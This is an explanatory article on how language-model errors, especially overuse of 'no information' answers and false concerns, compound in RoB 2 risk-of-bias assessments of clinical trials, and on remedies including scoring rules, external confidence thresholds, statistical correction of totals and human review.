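Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Are active video games useful in the development of gross motor skills*, assessed 20 trials involving children with conditions such as cerebral palsy. One trial, by Tarakci and colleagues, compared balance games on a Nintendo Wii with conventional balance training. Many children dropped out, at the same rate in both groups, and Li and colleagues chose "some concerns" for missing outcome data. Only one route through the flowchart leads to that judgement:

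1. Were there outcome data for nearly all participants (3.1)? "No", because many had dropped out. NI would lead to the same next question.
2. Is there evidence that the missing data did not bias the result (3.2)? "No".
3. Could dropping out depend on the outcome (3.3)? "Probably yes", since a child whose balance was not improving might stop coming. NI would again lead to the same next question.
4. Is it likely that it did (3.4)? "Probably no", because the drop-out rates were equal. This gives "some concerns".

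A model could answer "no information" at questions 3.1 and 3.3 without changing the judgement, but the same answer at question 3.4 would change both the judgement and the verdict on the whole trial to "high risk".

In another trial, by Ren and colleagues, 5% of the children in the games group and 20% of those in the comparison group dropped out. Higgins and colleagues list unequal drop-out as a reason to answer "yes" to 3.4, and Li and colleagues rated this domain "high risk". A model that always answered NI to 3.4 would give the same judgement as Li and colleagues on Ren's trial and a harsher one on Tarakci's.

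### The worst domain decides

A trial result has a low overall risk of bias only if all five domains are low risk. One high-risk domain makes the overall judgement "high risk". Otherwise it is "some concerns", although reviewers may raise it to "high risk" if concerns in several domains together substantially lower their confidence in the result.

A single omission in a trial report can therefore decide the verdict. Li and colleagues rated seven trials "some concerns" on randomisation because their reports called the allocation random but did not describe the method. For four of them, they mention no other concern. Under the official rules, omitting the method does not lead to "some concerns" if the allocation sequence was concealed, so these concerns must have come from question 1.2 or from the reviewers' own judgement.

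In the test by Huang and colleagues, ten language models followed the worst-domain rule in 94% to 100% of their overall judgements. A model's mistake about one domain will therefore usually carry through to its overall judgement.

Suppose a model wrongly raises a concern in each low-risk domain with probability p, and its errors are independent. A trial with five low-risk domains then keeps its overall low-risk verdict with probability (1 − p)⁵.

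| False concerns per domain | Trials that stay low risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |

Errors change fewer overall verdicts when they cluster in the same trials. If 10% of domains had false concerns, 90% of trials would stay low risk if the errors always occurred together, but only 50% would if no trial had more than one. With false concerns in 20% of domains, the figures would be 80% and zero.

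The ratings published by Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model's errors cluster somewhat within trials. Their human panel rated 15 trials "low risk" in every domain. OpenAI's o3 gave a higher risk rating in 17 of the 75 domain ratings for these trials (23%), and eight of the 17 were in two trials. If errors at that rate were independent, about four trials would have stayed at low risk in every domain, but seven did. Fifteen trials are too few to rule out chance.

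We can roughly estimate the effect of "no information" (NI) answers from the ROBOTO2 counts. For a trial with no problems, answering NI to any of six questions raises the verdict from low risk to at least "some concerns". The correct answer is "yes" for three of these questions and "no" for the other three. GPT-4o replaced 35% of the experts' "yes" answers and 45% of their "no" answers with NI. If it did so independently on each question, only about 5% of trials with no problems would keep their low-risk verdict (0.65³ × 0.55³). The same calculation gives 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17% for Llama 3.3 70B.

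These estimates probably overstate the effect of wrong "no information" answers. They use averages that include runs in which the model saw only one paragraph, and the errors would affect fewer trials if they clustered in the same ones. But the estimates also leave out the models' wrong "yes" and "no" answers.

The compounding matters most in reviews of well-run trials, because once one domain has "some concerns", a false concern in another usually doesn't change the overall verdict. In the full ROBOTO2 dataset, only 64 of 521 trials (12%) had a low overall risk, so an overcautious model had few low-risk verdicts to get wrong, though it could still turn "some concerns" into "high risk".

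### The 101 high-risk verdicts in the ROBOTO2 test

Chintalapati and colleagues compared overall verdicts on the 276 trials that raters had assessed with the ROBOTO2 tool. The model alone rated 101 trials "high risk", while the raters gave 47 that verdict. The model therefore raised false alarms on at least 54 (about 24%) of the 229 trials that the raters did not consider high risk.

Chintalapati and colleagues attribute the excess to the compounding of conservative answers and link it to overuse of "no information". But the tool was running GPT-3.5 when the raters used it, and GPT-3.5 almost never chose "no information". The excess therefore appears to come from wrong "yes" and "no" answers.

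Under the RoB 2 rules, a single wrong answer can make a trial high risk, either a "no" at question 1.2 or a "yes" at 5.2 or 5.3. The raters replaced 51% of GPT-3.5's answers on randomisation and 52% on selection of the reported result, compared with 35% on missing data and 35% on measurement. This fits the explanation, but some of the replacements may only have changed "yes" to "probably yes".

The released dataset includes the model's original answers and the raters' corrections. Researchers could correct only the model's "no information" answers, rerun the flowcharts and count how many of the 101 high-risk verdicts remain.

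The raters' verdicts are not an independent standard, because the raters had seen the model's answers and kept 57.6% of them. People tend to stay close to a suggestion they have seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Some of the raters' 47 high-risk verdicts may be false alarms if they accepted alarming answers that were wrong, and some of the 54 apparent false alarms may be trials with real flaws if they accepted reassuring answers that were wrong. Chintalapati and colleagues name anchoring as a limitation but did not measure it.

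The manual assessments make the comparison harder to interpret. The full dataset has 156 high-risk trials. Subtracting the 47 that were assessed with the tool leaves 109, or 44% of the 245 manually assessed trials, compared with 17% of the trials assessed with the tool. The model's 37% would look lenient against the manual raters' 44%.

However, the two sets contained different trials, and only two of the five raters used the tool. The published totals may also contain mistakes, since the figures for one domain add up to 638 trials instead of 521. If the total of 156 included the model's 101 high-risk verdicts instead of the raters' 47, the manual share would be only 22%. Randomly choosing which trials are assessed with suggestions and which without would show how much the suggestions influence raters.

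Experts also disagree when they have seen no suggestions. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three reviewers' consensus judgements differed significantly from those in the Cochrane reviews of the same trials. A warning that counts as a false alarm against one set of judgements may therefore be correct against the other.

Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. A customised version of ChatGPT gave more "low risk" overall judgements than people did.

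### How errors change the share of high-risk trials

Let π be the true share of high-risk trials. The share that a model reports as high risk depends on its sensitivity (the share of these trials it flags) and its specificity (the share of the others it does not):

Reported share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term covers correct warnings and the second covers false alarms. Gandhi and colleagues' panel rated 11 of 50 trials "high risk", so π is 22% if we treat the panel as correct. o3 flagged five of the 11, a sensitivity of 45%, and left 27 of the other 39 unflagged, a specificity of 69%. The formula gives 0.45 × 0.22 + 0.31 × 0.78, or 34%, which matches the share of trials o3 rated high risk. Like o3-mini-high, o3 missed many high-risk trials but still flagged too many overall.

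With the same sensitivity and specificity, o3 would report these shares in other collections of trials:

| True share of high-risk trials | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 22% | 34% |
| 36% | 36% |
| 60% | 40% |

The same model would overstate the risk in a collection of good trials and understate it in a collection of bad ones, because the share it reports hardly depends on the true share. These errors multiply any true difference between two collections by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here about 0.15, so a difference of 50 percentage points would appear as less than eight.

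This could mislead researchers who use a model's ratings to compare groups of trials. For instance, they might conclude that industry-funded and publicly funded trials are almost equally reliable when one group is much worse.

Errors can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose 20% of both old and new trials are high risk, and a model's sensitivity is 80% for both. If its specificity is 90% for new trials but only 70% for old ones, whose reports tend to leave out more details, it will rate 24% of the new trials and 40% of the old ones as high risk. Researchers would conclude that trial methods had improved, even though only the reporting had improved.

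### Why more models or more trials do not remove a shared lean

Combining several models' judgements helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models raises a false alarm on 20% of sound trials. A majority vote reduces that rate to about 10% if their errors are independent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), but leaves it at 20% if all three make their errors on the same trials.

Majority voting increases errors when most of the models are likely to make the same mistake. Lai and colleagues found that o3-mini-high tended to choose "some concerns" when a report lacked a standard term. If three models shared this habit, and each wrongly chose "some concerns" on 60% of such reports, independently of the others, a majority vote would be wrong on about 65% of them. With more models, the figure would approach 100%.

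Averaging numerical ratings doesn't remove a shared bias either. If each model's error is a shared bias b plus a random error of its own, averaging many models shrinks the random part towards zero but leaves b unchanged.

Assessing more trials doesn't remove this error. With 50 trials, a reported share of 34% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the panel's 22% falls within the range. With 5,000 trials, the margin would shrink to 1.3 points around the same wrong figure, making the result look more reliable than it is. Researchers can correct the count statistically if they know the model's error rates.

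Adding domains to a tool that uses the worst-domain rule would increase false alarms. With ten domains instead of five, and an independent 10% chance of a false concern in each, only 35% of sound trials would be rated low risk.

### Effects on certainty ratings and pooled results

Systematic reviewers use risk-of-bias verdicts in two main ways. The first is to rate how certain the evidence is. Most use GRADE, which has four levels from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find serious problems. Risk of bias is one such problem, as Higgins and colleagues note in Cochrane's handbook.

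Suppose the 50 trials in Gandhi and colleagues' study all addressed the same treatment. Reviewers using the original authors' judgements would see six high-risk trials. With o3's judgements they would see 17, and would be more likely to lower their certainty in the evidence. GRADE leaves this decision to the reviewers, so a few trials wrongly rated as high-risk might make no difference, especially if they are small.

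The second use is to decide which trials to include in the main analysis. Some reviewers leave out high-risk trials, and others keep only low-risk ones. Suppose a review has 20 sound trials of equal size that all estimate the same effect. If a model raises independent false concerns in 10% of domains, a reviewer who keeps only low-risk trials will have about 12 left, and the confidence interval around the pooled result will be about 30% wider than with all 20. With false concerns in 20% of domains, six or seven trials remain and the interval is about 75% wider than with all 20.

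A wider confidence interval can change a review's conclusion. Li and colleagues found that active video games improved balance and related skills by 0.51 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.81. An interval 75% wider around the same estimate would run from about −0.02 to 1.04, so the reviewers could no longer rule out that the games had no effect.

The estimate can also move if false alarms are more common among trials with particular results. Suppose ten older trials found an effect of 0.5 and ten newer ones an effect of 0.3, giving an average of 0.40. If a model wrongly flags five of the older trials because their reports are brief, and none of the newer ones, the average of the remaining 15 falls to 0.37.

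These examples show what could happen but don't establish how often it does. Chintalapati and colleagues did not calculate certainty ratings or pooled results from the model's verdicts. Gandhi and colleagues took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses, so their data can't show how o3's ratings would change any one pooled result.

### When caution is worth the false alarms

A cautious model may still be preferable if missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. Undetected flaws can make treatments look better than they are. Higgins and colleagues cite a large study in which missing or unclear double blinding was associated with odds ratios exaggerated by 23% in trials with subjectively assessed outcomes. There was little evidence of such exaggeration for deaths and other objective outcomes, so there is less reason to be cautious about blinding in trials that measure them.

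Suppose a missed flaw does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. An assessor minimises expected harm by flagging a trial whenever the probability of a serious flaw is above F ÷ (F + M). If a missed flaw is four times as harmful as a false alarm, this threshold is 20%, so most warnings about trials near the threshold will be false alarms.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flag is used. If a human reviewer rechecks every flagged trial, a false alarm may take half an hour to clear. If software excludes flagged trials automatically, the review loses sound evidence, and patients may miss out on a treatment that works. The loss is greatest when there are few trials to begin with.

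For RoB 2, Higgins and colleagues tell assessors to express concern only about problems likely to affect the conclusions people can draw from a trial. When the answers lead to "high risk", assessors should consider whether the problem is serious enough to justify that verdict, and override it if not. A fully automatic system that only applies the flowcharts skips this step.

Caution also helps little if a model can't tell flawed trials from sound ones. By the panel's standard, o3 raised 12 false alarms and missed six of the 11 high-risk trials. Flagging nothing would have missed all 11, and flagging everything would have raised 39 false alarms. o3's verdicts were better overall than both alternatives only if a missed flaw was between 2.4 and 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed flaw was worse than that, having people check all 50 trials would have been better than relying on o3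 to choose which ones to check.

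## What reduces the bias or corrects for it

Most remedies for excess "no information" (NI) answers assume a particular cause. Rewording a question makes sense if the prompt causes the problem, and supplying more documents makes sense if the model lacked evidence, so whether a remedy works is evidence about the cause. Reviewers can also correct the totals without changing individual answers, which can work whatever the cause.

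### Changing the questions and the prompt

Reviewers could split each signalling question into two steps. For question 1.1, they would first ask the model to quote any passage that describes how the researchers generated the allocation sequence. If the model found one, the next prompt would offer only "yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "no". If it found none, the next prompt would ask whether the trial's circumstances support "probably yes" or "probably no", and would also offer "no information". If models overuse "no information" because the prompt offers it, they should rarely give that answer wrongly when the trial report states the fact. If they overlook the passages, the errors would remain, and reviewers could trace them to the missing quotations.

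No published study appears to have tested this on RoB 2. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, came close. Their prompts directed the model to find the relevant sentences before judging, but kept "unclear" as a permitted judgement. They produced the prompts with GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a program that improves prompts automatically:

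1. A base model answers a set of training examples using a simple prompt.
2. A reflection model reads the answers and the mistakes, and proposes a better prompt.
3. GEPA scores the new prompt and keeps it unless another candidate is better all round.
4. The cycle repeats, in this study for about 428 scoring calls.

Li and colleagues did this for each of the seven domains in the first version of Cochrane's tool, in which the possible judgements are low, high and unclear risk. Each domain had 18 training and 12 validation examples, divided equally among the three judgements. They then tested the prompts on 100 trials from ten published meta-analyses, using the meta-analysts' judgements as reference answers. The table shows how often the models matched those answers.

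| Domain | Mistral Small 3.1 | GPT-5 Nano | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 77% | 80% | 79% |
| Allocation concealment | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 40% | 47% | 44% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 26% | 30% | 39% |
| Selective reporting | 47% | 39% | 78% |
| Other bias | 38% | 30% | 40% |

In most disagreements, the models answered "unclear" where the meta-analysts had chosen low or high risk. On incomplete outcome data, GPT-5 Nano recognised only 19% of the low-risk trials. Li and colleagues attribute this caution to the optimised prompts, which required explicit detail. In one case, a report mentioned pre-labelled envelopes but not whether they were sealed, opaque or numbered. The meta-analysts had judged concealment low risk, while the model answered "unclear", and Li and colleagues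 agreed with the model.

Looking for the evidence first therefore did not remove the caution while "unclear" was still an option. The training examples may have contributed, because a third of them were "unclear", while the meta-analysts gave that judgement to only 11 of the 100 trials on selective reporting. A prompt tuned to those examples would choose "unclear" too often for these trials.

Li and colleagues also ran three sets of hand-written prompts from earlier studies on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GEPA's prompts had a median accuracy of 59%, compared with 38% to 49% for the others. But two of the three sets used a tool with four possible answers, none of them "unclear", so the researchers converted every "probably yes" and "probably no" to "unclear". This made the answers from those prompts seem less definite than they were. Even so, all three sets were more accurate than GEPA's prompts on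 incomplete outcome data (55% to 68%, against 39%).

Chintalapati and colleagues added worked examples to the single-paragraph prompt, but these did not help much either. F1 stayed at 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rose from 0.58 to 0.60 for GPT-3.5. To save space, the researchers also removed the explanations of when to choose each answer, which may have offset any benefit from the examples. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models already understood the answer options.

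Sometimes the question is unclear. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a 21-item yes/no checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. One item was whether a study reported the size of each group for all its statistical models. The language models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for one statistical model, while the experts required them for all. The researchers split this item in two, made others more specific and dropped four. Agreement with the experts rose for every language model, from kappas of 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73.

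Dropping difficult items probably accounts for some of that gain. The checklist also had no NI option, and in the researchers' examples the models answered "yes" too readily, so the study is not evidence about abstention. It does show that ambiguous wording can be mistaken for a fault in the model. Reviewers can't rewrite Cochrane's questions, but they can give a model their team's agreed written instructions.

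### Stating the scoring rule

If a model's threshold for answering is too high, reviewers could try telling it what threshold to use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to solve the opposite problem, that models guess too often. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so a guess can only improve a model's score, and developers who select models by those scores end up with models that guess.

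Their remedy is the kind of stated scoring rule that Moon later tested, in which abstaining earns t points and a model should answer only if it is more than t likely to be right. A penalty of L points for a wrong answer, with 0 for abstaining, creates the same incentive if

t = L ÷ (1 + L)

A threshold of 75% thus corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. (An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

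A low threshold t should reduce over-abstention, but it made a clear difference for only one of the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on 4,326 factual questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right with no scoring rule and 46% right when told never to abstain, so it had been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 improved by at most one percentage point. All four models abstained more as t rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

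The small open models that Moon tested hardly responded to the threshold. Wording had more influence, with four versions of the same 75% rule producing abstention rates from 10% to 35%. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Poor estimates of their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain the failure.

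The rule would also need adapting for RoB 2, where NI is sometimes the correct answer. Rewarding every NI would encourage models to overuse it. The simplest alternative is to score NI like any other answer, with one point if the report lacks the information and none if it doesn't.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon's alternative takes the decision away from the model:

1. Ask the question and tell the model never to abstain.
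2. In a new conversation, show the model the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is correct. Record the probability it assigns to "true".
3. Do the same for questions with known answers, and work out how often the model is right at each level of that probability. This step is called recalibration. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it assigns 90% to "true", 90% becomes 60%.
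4. Show the answer if the recalibrated probability is above the chosen threshold. Otherwise, record an abstention.

Moon compared this with a prompt that stated the threshold and listed "I abstain" as a permitted reply. Listing that reply by itself makes models abstain far more. The results are averages for 12 versions of four models on 500 factual questions.

| Threshold | Answered, external threshold | Correct, of those answered | Answered, "I abstain" prompt |
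|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% |

At 50%, the external threshold scored clearly higher than the prompt. Moon found no clear sign that the threshold was better at choosing which questions to answer, so it probably scored higher by answering more of them. This suggests a response bias, with the prompted models setting their cut-off too high, rather than a failure to tell easy questions from hard ones. At 75%, the two methods' scores were too close to separate.

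The results in the table depend on recalibrating with questions from the same sources as the test. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied the 75% threshold to PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of the questions. Fewer than 75% of those answers were correct, so the models scored worse than if they had always abstained. They also scored 0.071 points per question lower than with the "I abstain" prompt. The same level of confidence evidently corresponded to different accuracy on the two sets. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the external threshold beat the prompt by 0.104 points at 50%, with no clear difference at 75%.

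A review team could recalibrate a model on the manual ROBOTO2 assessments, but those all concern child-health trials. The same confidence might correspond to a different accuracy for trials of surgery in adults, or for a different signalling question, so the team would need to check some answers from its own review before trusting the threshold. In one of Moon's experiments, 100 labelled questions were too few to do better than always abstaining, but 200 were enough.

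### Training a model to abstain

If post-training caused the bias, more training might remove it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of training the open model Qwen3-14B on factual questions and tested both at thresholds of 65% and 85%.

One method was reinforcement learning, with a score that rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones more heavily at higher thresholds. Before training, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. After training, it answered 28% to 46%, depending on the version of the training, and got 22% to 31% of those wrong. The results changed with the random seed, so the researchers could not establish that any version was better than the others.

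A weakness in this kind of training may be part of the reason. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training favours attempts that score above the average of the rest. If no attempt is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change how they compare. The model then learns nothing from that question about when the penalty for a mistake is too high to risk answering.

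The other approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict whether each answer was correct. Terven and colleagues compared it with a recalibrated filter like Moon's. On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 31% of questions, compared with 20% for the filter, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23%. The selector also beat the filter on NQ-Open, a different set of questions, but still scored lower than always abstaining would have. Training had made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities were not reliable enough on new material.

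Trained abstention can also be fragile. Moon trained Olmo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it on others. A lower threshold should produce more answers, but the model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered steadily less as the threshold rose, but the added sentence still made it answer more often.

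These experiments show that further training can substantially change a model's abstention rate. Neither study varied the safety data, so they don't establish whether safety training made the original rate wrong.

### Supplying the missing evidence

Giving models the full paper generally improves their answers, but some of what they need is in figures, tables or other documents. In the test by Li and colleagues, models often judged incomplete outcome data "unclear" when the drop-out numbers were in a flow diagram that the text conversion had lost.

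Recent systems still have this problem. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes language-model agents that carry out a whole systematic review, including RoB 2 judgements that a person must check. The agents can't reliably extract data from figures, supplementary files or complicated multi-page tables. They also sometimes read the wrong table, or confuse all randomised participants with those who followed the treatment plan.

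Confusing those two groups would make an automatic calculation of missing data wrong. In the earlier example of a trial with outcomes for 111 of 120 people, if only 98 had followed the plan, software that used 98 instead of 111 would calculate that 82% of people had outcomes instead of 92.5%. A sensible design would have the model extract and quote the two numbers, let code divide them to avoid arithmetic errors, and allow NI only if a number is missing. A reviewer could then check two quotations instead of reading the whole paper.

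For questions 5.1 to 5.3, a tool would have to find the trial's registry entry or protocol and compare it with the paper. Apparently no one has published a test of a risk-of-bias system that does this. Testing one would be a good way to check the missing-evidence explanation. If that explanation is right, wrong NI answers should fall sharply on these three questions and hardly change on question 1.1, where the evidence is usually in the paper.

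### Correcting totals with a human-checked sample

Researchers who only need to know how many trials are high risk don't have to correct each verdict. If they know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the share it reports. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

Corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

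Suppose a model rates 37% of trials high risk, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%. The corrected share is (0.37 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20. We can check this with 1,000 trials, of which 200 are high risk. The model flags 170 of those (85%) and 200 of the other 800 (25%), for a total of 370, or 37%.

The formula gives the right total but doesn't show which 200 of the 370 flagged trials are false alarms, or which 30 high-risk trials the model missed. It also magnifies chance errors in the reported share, here by a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60). For o3, whose sensitivity and specificity sum to only about 1.15, the factor would be nearly seven, so the corrected figure would be almost useless.

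The correction fails if the error rates differ in the new material. Suppose the new trials have less detailed reports, and specificity falls to 65%. If the true share is still 20%, the model now flags 45%. A researcher who still assumes a specificity of 75% will estimate the share as (0.45 − 0.25) ÷ 0.60, or 33%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a human-checked sample more directly:

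Estimate = model's share in the whole collection + (humans' share − model's share in the checked sample)

For example, a model might flag 37% of 2,000 trials. In a separate random sample of 200 from the same collection, it might flag 74 (37%) while reviewers find 40 (20%). The method would then estimate 37% + (20% − 37%) = 20%, with a valid margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points. The reviewers' 200 verdicts alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so using the model makes this estimate less precise. A later version of the method gives a poor model less weight, which would reduce the margin to about 4.9 points. The method saves much more work when the model usually agrees with the reviewers.

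Like the Rogan–Gladen formula, prediction-powered inference corrects totals but not individual verdicts. It also fails if the checked sample comes from material where the model's error rates differ. Drawing the sample at random from the trials under study avoids this. Reviewers should judge the sample without seeing the model's answers, which could influence theirs. Both methods treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so any mistakes the reviewers make carry over into the corrected totals.

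### Human review

In a joint policy, *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane and three partner organisations call for human oversight whenever reviewers use AI. Reviewers must fully report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, which would include proposed answers to signalling questions. They are responsible for the finished review and for the decision to use AI. Cochrane adds that they must ensure AI does not compromise the review's methods or integrity.

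According to Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study*, guidance from March 2026 covers the use of AI at each stage of a review. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for the study from 48 submissions, and says that taking part is not an endorsement.

Reviewers can focus on checking the answers most likely to be wrong. In the averaged ROBOTO2 counts, 34% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were NI, and these included 51% of its errors. If reviewers had rechecked only the NI answers and changed every wrong one to the experts' choice, Claude's agreement with the experts would have risen from 61% to 81%. For GPT-4o, rechecking the NI answers would have meant rechecking 48% of all its answers and would have raised agreement from 52% to 82%. It would have barely changed GPT-3.5's agreement, because GPT-3.5 hardly ever answered NI.

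This kind of checking is easier if the model shows the passage behind each answer. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRoB-1, an open-weight system developed partly because language models' judgements lacked traceable links to the trial report. NI answers, which most need checking, also take the longest to check, because there is no passage to show and the reviewer has to search the paper.
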